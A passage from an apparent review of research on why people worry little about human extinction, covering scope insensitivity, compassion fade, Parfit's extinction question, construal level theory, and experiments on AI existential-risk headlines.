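In the camp experiments, unlike the bird survey, the number of people saved stayed the same and only the number in danger changed. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* groups the result with other evidence that people care about the proportion of victims they can help. The plane would meet 45% of a small camp's need for water, but only 2% of a large camp's. This finding is hard to apply to extinction. Preventing extinction would save everyone in danger, so a preference for helping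 a high proportion of victims should make prevention more attractive.

*If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (Slovic, 2006) extends the argument from laboratory experiments to genocide. If every life has equal value, saving 88 people is worth 88 times as much as saving one. Slovic argues that feelings instead rise steeply with the first lives saved and then level off. Saving the first life matters a great deal to people, but they would probably feel no difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88 if they considered the two cases separately.

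Slovic uses the curve to help explain why governments and their citizens did so little while 800,000 people were being killed in Rwanda in 1994. Genocides also involve wars, alliances and sovereignty, and he does not claim that numbing is the whole explanation. He also notes that the Asian tsunami of December 2004 drew an outpouring of help despite its huge number of victims. His remedy is to rely less on feeling and more on laws and institutions that require a response to mass murder whether or not anyone is moved by it.

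### One at a time or side by side

In the bird survey, each shopper saw only one number. Without a comparison, both 20,000 and 200,000 dead birds sound like a lot. The psychologist Christopher Hsee distinguished separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which they see several together. Citing his work, Kahneman and colleagues say that the difference between two large numbers may make little impression on people unless they see both.

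The students with $10 million to give away put more weight on the number of lives saved when they compared treatments side by side. After setting their minimum requirements, they ranked three treatments. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people who died each year from a disease, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Most students ranked the third treatment first, although it saved the smallest proportion. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that more than 60% did so, but their percentages add up to about 110%, so the exact figure is doubtful. The question also now stated how many lives each treatment would save, which may have helped as much as the comparison did.

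Joint evaluation can also reverse people's priorities. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors to rate the importance of two problems, damage to coral reefs and a rise in a bone marrow cancer among the elderly. The reefs averaged 3.78 when people rated them first, and the cancer averaged 3.24. When rated second, after the other problem, the cancer averaged 4.26 and the reefs 3.62. People who had seen only one problem seem to have judged the reefs as serious environmental damage and the cancer as a minor public health issue. They considered whether health matters more than reefs only once they had seen both.

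People may likewise underrate a threat of extinction if they judge it alone. Someone who reads about a dangerous technology may compare it only with other technologies, not with crime or the cost of housing. An opinion poll that lists all these problems together could then elicit more concern than that person usually feels.

Kahneman and colleagues accept that people respond to quantity when they see several versions, but they do not think this vindicates the surveys, because showing people two numbers suggests to them that the numbers matter. Boyle (2010) argues that shoppers in a real market can compare products before they buy, so a survey that hides the alternatives is harder than an ordinary purchase. By then, many economists had moved to surveys that show respondents several options at different levels. Answers to these surveys tend to be more sensitive to scope, though there is some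 evidence that they also exaggerate what people would really pay.

### One child or two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) argue in *Compassion Fade* that sympathy can fall as the number of victims rises, and that the fall may begin with the second victim. If sympathy only levelled off, two victims should still get at least as much help as one.

Researchers asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to one or two hungry children. Some students saw a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, others saw Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, and the rest saw both and read that the money would go to both. Students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair, 30% less. Those shown one child also felt better about giving than those shown both.

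Participants in that study gave no real money. In a second study, 168 students had just earned 70 kronor and could donate some of it to Save the Children. On average, they gave 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two, a drop of 12%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if we rule out in advance that two children might attract more money. Under the more common two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

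Another 107 students saw groups of one, two and eight children while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that pull the cheeks into a smile. Average donations fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two, and the muscles were less active for two children than for one. The researchers interpreted this activity as a sign of the good feeling that comes with compassion or the prospect of helping. In a further experiment, describing several children as a single unit reversed the fall. People's responses therefore seem to depend on both the number of lives and whether they see one thing or many.

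These experiments are part of a larger body of research on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to anonymous victims described in statistics. In September 2015, for example, newspapers around the world printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. According to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May drew much less coverage. But many people also learned of the crisis from the photographs, or were reminded of it, so the rise in donations does not isolate the effect of seeing one identifiable victim.

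The laboratory evidence for the effect is less secure than its fame suggests. In 2023 Maier and colleagues published a registered replication, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers collect any data. They repeated an American experiment in which people had given more to Rokia than to a cause described in statistics, and found no such difference among about 1,000 participants. This finding makes small effects in this field harder to trust, including the one in the Swedish study with real money. It does not directly refute the studies comparing one child with two, in which every child had a name and a face.

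There is broader evidence that concern stops growing as numbers get large than that it shrinks, since flat responses appear in studies of birds, wilderness, road injuries and disease. A levelling off of concern is therefore a safer explanation for a lack of worry about extinction than a decline.

### From thousands to billions

The effect of scope insensitivity depends on how concern grows with the number of deaths. A disaster that kills 8 billion people has a million times as many victims as one that kills 8,000. If concern is proportional to deaths, the larger disaster receives a million times as much concern. If concern is proportional to deaths raised to the power of 0.3, it receives about 63 times as much (1,000,000^0.3). If concern is proportional to the logarithm of deaths, it receives about 2.5 times as much.

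| How concern grows | Concern about 8 billion deaths, compared with 8,000 | Chance of 8 billion deaths that causes as much concern as 8,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 1,000,000 times | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths to the power 0.3 | 63 times | 1 in 63 |
| Logarithm of deaths | 2.5 times | 1 in 2.5 |

The last column assumes that people multiply their concern by the probability, which they often do not. If they did, someone whose concern grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths would treat a 10% chance of extinction as less serious than the certain loss of a small town. The logarithmic ratio also depends on the unit, rising from 2.5 to 7.6 if people think in thousands of deaths.

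A power of 0.3 is a plausible choice. An experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe found that people's impressions of the death tolls of wars followed a power of 0.32. The results on payments imply lower values: about 0.23 for road injuries, 0.22 for Carson's drinking water and 0.02 for birds. But the power also depends on how the numbers are presented. When the war experiment presented the same totals as deaths per day, the power rose to 0.99, meaning that people's impressions were almost exactly proportional to the death tolls.

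All these values come from disasters much smaller than extinction. The deadliest disease in the grant experiment killed 290,000 people a year, and the world's population is about 28,000 times as large. Nobody knows whether a curve that fits thousands of deaths still holds for billions. Studies of how much people will pay can't settle the question either, because no household could pay a million times as much to save a million times as many lives.

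There is also reason to expect the curves to fail as deaths approach the whole population. With a power of 0.3, the death of all 8 billion people is only 3% worse than the death of 7.2 billion, and with a logarithm it is 0.5% worse. Neither curve accounts for the difference between a few survivors and none, which only experiments about extinction itself can examine. "Everyone" is also easier to grasp than a number such as 200,000. Readers know without any comparison that it is the largest possible number and that it includes them and their families, whereas the shoppers in Atlanta were asked about the deaths of birds.

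A flat curve also does not show how high concern should be. The average of $88 that people offered for 200,000 birds may have been too low, or the $80 offered for 2,000 may have been too high. If Kahneman is right that the picture in people's minds determines their level of concern, extinction should worry them about as much as any smaller disaster that they picture with equal distress. Insensitivity to numbers therefore cannot explain why anyone would worry less about extinction than about a plane crash. People who do must either have a weaker picture of extinction or doubt that it will happen.

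## Experiments on judgments about human extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a catastrophe that leaves no survivors is much worse than one that leaves a few. He also predicted how most people would answer, but nobody published a test of his prediction until 2019.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. He then asked whether the difference between peace and 99% dead is greater than the difference between 99% and 100% dead. He expected most people to say yes, but he thought the second difference was greater.

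Someone who counts only deaths will agree with the majority, because going from peace to 99% dead adds 99 times as many deaths as going from 99% to 100%. But if future lives also count, it matters that a surviving 1% could eventually rebuild, while extinction would be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts humanity's potential at 10^16 future lives at least, on assumptions he considers conservative, which is over a million times the number of people alive today. McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, likewise argued that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance.

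### How the public answered

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction on about 2,500 people. They first asked 183 Americans simpler questions, and 78% said human extinction would be bad. The 183 participants also rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, giving an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not say what the catastrophe was. They lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Of the 257 people who read this basic version, 213 ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected. Only those 213 then judged which difference was greater, and 50 of them (23%) thought that going from 80% dead to 100% dead was worse than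 going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The researchers describe these 50 people as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants read one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The third kept the original deaths, but participants were also reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the death of 80% and go on to a long future. In the last, any survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even if 80% of people died first.

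The team repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. It also ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
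| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages include only participants who gave the expected ranking. This matters most for the students, because a third of those who read the basic version ranked the outcomes differently and were excluded. The pattern still holds when everyone is counted. The share rises from 19% in the basic version to 67% with a very good future among the British participants, and from 16% to 60% among the Americans. Some of the test statistics printed for the British study do not match its counts, but the counts alone show differences well beyond what chance would be likely to produce. Only the sterility result in the American sample is doubtful, because chance would produce a gap at least as large about 6% of the time.

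Parfit's prediction was therefore right about members of the public, at least in Britain and the United States, but wrong about people who work on or care most about these risks, though only 28 of them answered the basic version's second question. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate such people. These people may also have learned the view after getting involved, since Parfit's argument is well known among them.

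### Why a reminder changes the answer

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and that judged by those deaths alone, losing 80% of people is nearly as bad as losing everyone. They also think that people overlook the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. They designed the zebra and sterility versions to reduce the influence of the immediate harm on people's judgments, and the reminder to make people give more weight to the future.

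Neither of the first two is a clean test. People may be used to thinking of wild animals as species and of humans as individuals, however much sympathy they feel. If everyone became sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. This would harm people already alive, and the harm would be much milder if a fifth of the population could still have children.

Scope insensitivity could also produce the common answer, whether or not people consider the future. If concern grows with the number of deaths to the power of 0.3, the death of 80% of people causes 94% as much concern as the death of everyone. But scope insensitivity cannot explain why the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, because the reminder did not change the number of deaths.

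The reminder may have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted. Kahneman made the same complaint about surveys that show people two numbers. The version with the very good future changed several things at once, any of which could have raised the share from 50% to 77%. It made the future happy, said that humanity would recover, whereas the reminder said only that it could, and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

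These results don't explain why people worry so little about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 80% of humanity still thinks it is the worst outcome on the list, and should be alarmed by either. The common answer may explain only why people don't see extinction as uniquely bad among catastrophes.

### Is the common answer a mistake?

Whether the majority is wrong depends on how many future lives extinction would prevent and how much each of them counts. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths. Killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion deaths and prevents F future lives. If the loss of each future life counts for w times as much as a death today, extinction is uniquely bad when

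1.6 billion + wF > 6.4 billion, or wF > 4.8 billion.

With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, extinction is uniquely bad if w, the value of a future life relative to a present one, exceeds about one in two million. Somebody who expects only 10 billion more people to be born would need to value each at almost half a present life to reach the same conclusion. If w is zero, extinction is never uniquely bad, however long the future might have been.

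Many philosophers set w at zero. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." One argument is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who is never born cannot be worse off. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the majority who give the common answer have made no error.

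Narveson's neutrality about adding happy people is a good reply to anyone who treats the common answer as a simple mistake, but it is less convincing as an account of what the participants were thinking, because most laypeople do not seem to share it. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then to add one extremely happy person. On a scale where 4 meant the world was equally good and 7 meant it was much better, the average was 5.06. Adding an extremely unhappy person instead scored 3.08, almost as far below 4.

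In a second study, 369 people judged the effect of adding a person to an empty world or to one that already held 10 billion people. On average, they thought a happy person improved both worlds, but improved the empty one more (5.64) than the populated one (4.74). Because these are averages, some participants may well have been neutral. Caviola and colleagues also describe an experiment by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought the child's happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, while only 15% thought that suffering mattered and happiness did not.

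Responses to the very good future also suggest that people give some weight to those who might never exist. The promise of happy descendants raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which is hard to explain otherwise, unless the mention of lost knowledge and culture caused the whole increase. People may also want humanity to continue for its own sake. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people prefer a long future with few people alive at a time, such as a million for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one.

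But people can care about future generations and still see no great loss in losing a future they expect to be mediocre. The 183 Americans in Schubert's opening survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Caviola and colleagues found that even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, the average participant required 62% of a population to be happy before its existence was good overall. Anyone who doubts that humanity will meet that standard has a reason for the common answer other than neglect or neutrality.

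The people most likely to have made a mistake are those whose answer depends on the reminder. It raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Unless these people were only giving the answer they thought was wanted, without the reminder they leave out something they themselves consider important. Unlike the format of a question, the long-term consequences are relevant to how bad extinction is. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans gave the common answer even after the reminder, and the experiment doesn't show that they were wrong.

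Some evidence links reflection to Parfit's view. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and Caviola's participants leaned further towards the population with more total happiness when prompted to reflect. But philosophers reflect a good deal and still disagree. In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert concludes that ordinary views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it. A useful further experiment would remind another group of the grief and suffering of the 80% who die. If that moved answers back just as easily, many people would have no settled view that could be mistaken.

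### Extinction prevention against other aims

Parfit's question compares catastrophes only with each other, but governments must also weigh preventing them against paying for hospitals and schools. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. In the three studies that included a question about whether extinction within a century would be good or bad, 66–70% of people said it would be bad, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two reasons go beyond the immediate victims, which is further evidence against neutrality.

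When 185 Americans considered the matter on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. They thought that the world should spend 11% of its income on it (the median answer), and guessed that it was spending 2%. Another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other aims, and it came sixth on average:

| Aim | Average rank (1 = most important) |
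|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

Seeing treatments side by side made the students with $10 million to give away pay more attention to the number of lives saved. Here, comparison seems to have moved extinction lower on the list. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the samples were different and people easily agree with a statement that something important should come first.

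People also disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction prevention, which the average doesn't show. Its ranks had the widest spread of all eight aims, with a standard deviation of 2.73. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The median American estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% in both samples, so people did not rank preventing it low because they thought the chance negligible. But when the 185 Americans were asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority, their median answer was 30%, and 71% of them named a figure above their own estimate. In expected value, a 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is equivalent to 400 million deaths, and a 30% chance is equivalent to 2.4 billion.

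This may not be scope insensitivity, though it resembles it, because the expected value of a policy also depends on how much it reduces the risk, which the question about thresholds leaves out. Someone who thinks that money would barely reduce the risk can consistently put healthcare first. Of the 185 people, 92% thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk, but this includes those who thought it could only be reduced slightly. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how large a reduction people thought possible. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the ability of governments to reduce the risk at 5.8 and that of a typical citizen at 3.0. This difference fits Fiske's explanation of why people who expected nuclear war did so little about it.

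The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. One group first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority, then answered the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it had no detectable effect on how people prioritised preventing extinction relative to five other aims. On a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score favours preventing extinction, the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54.

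In another experiment, 568 Americans either answered the questions straight away or first took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of the trained group passed the practice questions, but their priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's (−0.69 and −0.68). The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%, so more of them thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

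Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. Untreated Americans averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in another two months later, on nearly the same question. That difference is far larger than the effect of either intervention, and the two groups favoured opposite sides. Question order may explain it, because the group with the negative score had already estimated how likely extinction was, and the other group had not. If so, priorities can shift a good deal, though teaching people arithmetic apparently doesn't shift them much.

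### Evidence from other countries

Of the 143 people in the Chinese sample, 70% thought extinction would be bad, a result similar to the American one. Their median estimate was 15% and their median threshold was 40%. Neither median differed significantly from the American one, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, reasoning that people there tend to be more optimistic about the future.

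Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey for *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*. They asked 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa to rate twelve principles about what the living owe to future generations. Ratings for principles about survival and avoiding harm were high in every country and varied little between them. Ratings for principles about sharing benefits and burdens fairly between generations varied more and were especially low in Japan.

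Respondents tended to rate most of the principles as good, so their approval of human survival is weak evidence of how much they would give up for it. The survey also asked which principles would justify particular policies, such as higher taxes to limit climate change or bans on developing risky technologies, including AI. Many respondents who found no principle persuasive had rated the principles highly in the abstract, and their comments often mentioned the taxes and bans. Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that these respondents objected more to the policies than to the principles.

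Nobody in that survey answered Parfit's question, so the evidence on whether people find extinction uniquely bad still comes from Britain and the United States. The original team ran the replications, and no other group appears to have published one. Lucius Caviola co-authored both Schubert's study and Coleman's, which makes independent work particularly valuable.

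## Experiments and field studies on psychological distance

The Americans surveyed by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues did not consider the risk of extinction within a century negligible, yet on average they gave preventing it a low priority. One possible reason is that a danger that may not arrive until the 2090s is easy to leave for later. Psychologists have a well-known theory about how this kind of distance changes people's thinking. Climate campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel closer, an approach the theory seems to support, but a very large experiment found little sign of the theory's central effect.

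### Construal level theory

Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a 2010 review, describes how psychological distance affects a person's construal of something, meaning the way they picture it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory with the example of a wedding. A woman whose friend is getting married next year will probably think of well-dressed guests and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before the wedding, she will be thinking about what to wear and how to get to the ceremony from her hotel.

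The theory distinguishes four kinds of psychological distance: time, place, social closeness and likelihood. Trope and Liberman argued that greater distance of any kind makes people think more abstractly, focusing more on an action's purpose than its steps, and more on the whole than its parts. This abstract thinking then affects what people decide and do.

Liberman and Trope tested the link between distance and abstraction in 1998 by asking people to imagine doing various things either tomorrow or next year. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* gives the example of moving into a new apartment. People who imagined moving next year were more likely to think of it as "starting a new life", while people who imagined moving tomorrow were more likely to think of it as "packing and moving boxes".

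*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* explains that environmental psychologists usually take the theory to mean that people picture a nearby danger more concretely and are therefore more likely to act on it. But the theory could also support the opposite prediction. People who think abstractly about a protest consider why it is worthwhile, not how inconvenient it will be, so in January they may gladly agree to give up a Saturday in November. Distance could therefore make people more willing to support a cause in principle but slower to act on it. This fits the Americans in Fiske's review, who mostly supported a nuclear freeze but did nothing about it. Another possible explanation is that answering a pollster is much easier than organising a petition.

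### How far away is extinction by AI?

The four kinds of distance apply to extinction in different ways. Distance in time depends on whose forecast a person accepts. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but someone who expects dangerous AI only in the 2090s may not live to see it.

Physical distance applies more to the cause of extinction than to the outcome. The companies developing AI may be thousands of miles away, but extinction would reach every town. Social distance is also hard to apply to the outcome. *Values interact with psychological distance* notes that people are more likely to believe that climate change will harm others than that it will harm them. Nobody can consistently believe this about an extinction in their own lifetime, because it would kill them too. They can still picture the victims as strangers if they expect it to happen after they die.

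Of the four psychological distances, likelihood is the hardest to use as an explanation for why people are so calm about extinction. In construal level theory, an unlikely event is distant by definition, so someone who is calm only because she doubts that extinction will happen also counts as psychologically distant from it. Unless researchers measure the four distances separately, "extinction feels remote" may mean only that people don't expect it to happen.

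Time is easier to separate from belief, because an experimenter can change the date while keeping the total probability the same. People could still have good reasons to worry less about a later danger. Spreading the same probability over more years lowers the risk each year, and a later danger leaves more time to find a remedy. An experimenter would have to rule out these reasons before calling the difference in worry a bias.

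### Climate change

Psychologists have studied distance most thoroughly in the case of climate change. Campaigners have often used pictures of threatened animals. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) explains the usual objection, that such pictures make the problem seem abstract because it appears to be happening far away, to animals that most people have probably never encountered. The standard advice was to make the danger seem closer.

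Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The psychological distance of climate change*, found some support for this advice. People who saw climate change as less distant were generally more concerned about it. But people who thought it would harm developing countries most were also more prepared to act, even though those countries are far away. The researchers recommended telling people about both local and distant effects where appropriate. Their results are correlations, so they do not establish cause. People who already worry about climate change may read more about it, and so learn more about its local effects.

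Experiments can avoid this problem by changing how distant the danger seems. In 2010, researchers asked people to mark the year 2020 on a line that began in the current year. For some people the line ended in 2025, so 2020 was two thirds of the way along. For others it ended in 2085, so 2020 was close to the start. The two groups considered the same date and differed only in how near it felt. According to *Climate Change From a Distance*, the people with the longer line felt closer to 2020, and this feeling predicted their intentions and the environmental behaviour they reported.

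Other experiments have been less encouraging. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a systematic review, describes one in which Soliman and colleagues made distant consequences feel imminent and appealed to social norms, or shared standards of behaviour. Neither approach had an effect on its own, but together they increased people's intentions and the actions they reported taking in the following weeks. This fits the idea that people take their cue from others, as they did in the smoke-filled room. A person may need to believe both that the danger is near and that other people are acting on it.

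*Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports an online experiment in Germany that found the effect stated in its title. According to its summary of earlier work, surveys consistently find that people who see the consequences as closer are more willing to act, but experiments that change the distance have mixed results. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, likewise concludes that there is little evidence that reducing distance works on its own.

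A campaign of this kind can fail because its message doesn't make the danger feel closer, or because people feel that the danger is closer but still don't act. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* reports inconsistent effects even on how distant the danger feels. Some campaigns may therefore have failed because their messages didn't change that feeling, and those failures don't show that distance is unimportant.

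van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed this research systematically and concluded that there is little evidence for treating distance as a major barrier. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer does not reliably make them do more.

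The polls are of little use for understanding how people think about extinction, because people can see floods and fires that scientists have linked to climate change but cannot see an extinction that has already begun. The findings about action are more relevant. If most people think a danger is already here and still do less than campaigners hope, something other than distance must be holding many of them back. They may think that their own efforts are futile, which was also Fiske's explanation for inaction on nuclear war. This problem is probably worse with AI, because a person worried about the climate can at least drive less, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone worried about extinction by AI.

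### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on construal level theory. In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined many of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, which can make an effect look larger than it is or make one appear where none exists. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for this bias, the estimated effect was close to zero. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had also found no credible evidence for the effect, and offered its analysis as a prediction of the results of a large replication project then in preparation.

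For that project, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people between July 2023 and October 2024. Calderon and colleagues published the final version of the results in April 2026. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. Two repeated well-known earlier studies, including Liberman and Trope's comparison of tomorrow with next year. For the other two, on social distance and likelihood, the team found no suitable study to repeat, so it adapted the same method. Participants read a list of actions and chose between two descriptions of each, one about why a person does it and one about how. The more "why" descriptions they chose, the more abstractly they were thinking.

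The table shows the size of each effect, which is the difference between the distant and close groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the distant group thought more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Participants | Effect in the original study | Effect in the replication (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
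| Place | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | 2,926 | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

An effect of 0.92 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one from the distant group would be the more abstract thinker about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People who imagined acting next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and those who imagined acting tomorrow chose 9.09. This difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once the team left out people who had failed a question checking that they understood the task.

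Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this seems to be an artifact of the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions generally sound more flattering than the concrete ones, and people choose flattering descriptions for someone close to them. When the researchers allowed for this, the effect almost disappeared (0.006).

The original studies may have found much larger effects because their samples were so small. The typical earlier experiment had 70 participants. An experiment needs 4,927 participants, about 70 times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. With only 70 participants, only a large difference is statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, they will mostly publish overestimates.

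Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which argues that the project included many inattentive participants and people who were not answering in their native language. It also criticises the translations, calls some of the manipulations of distance weak or confusing, and says that the manipulation checks did not test the manipulations participants had experienced. It cites recent large, preregistered studies that support the theory. Its reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication both show an effect of distance in time.

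Calderon and colleagues found much the same effects after excluding the 17% of participants who had failed the comprehension question, and no sign that the results depended on country or language, which weakens some of these criticisms. The complaint about the checks has some force, because participants rated how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt in an experiment other than their own, with the wording only as close as possible to the original. For descriptions that were equally flattering, Calderon's team found an effect of 0.12 in the predicted direction, so the dispute about time is mainly over how large the effect is.

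The replication undermines the claim that extinction seems abstract because it seems far away. Fiske's review already gave some reason to doubt this claim, because Americans described nuclear war more abstractly than survivors of Hiroshima did, and lack of experience explains that difference at least as well as distance does. Distance may still influence worry or action, which the replication did not measure. People may care less about later events without picturing them any more abstractly. The replication also relied on a single questionnaire, which covers only the difference between why and how.

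### Headlines about AI

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that stories about machines escaping human control draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

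The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories differed in content but not tone. One group saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, another saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had another 4,800 Americans.

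Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still look significant by chance. The last column therefore gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.

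| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
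| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and on several measures it rose slightly. The exception was the rating of the impact of these harms in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, where the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

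These experiments measured what people thought AI might do, not how frightened they were. The rating of capability is also ambiguous, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. *The Day After* had nearly the opposite effect, increasing some people's worry but not their estimates of the probability. One reason may be that the film depicted a danger everyone already knew about, while people can learn from a news story that experts take a danger seriously, which is new evidence.

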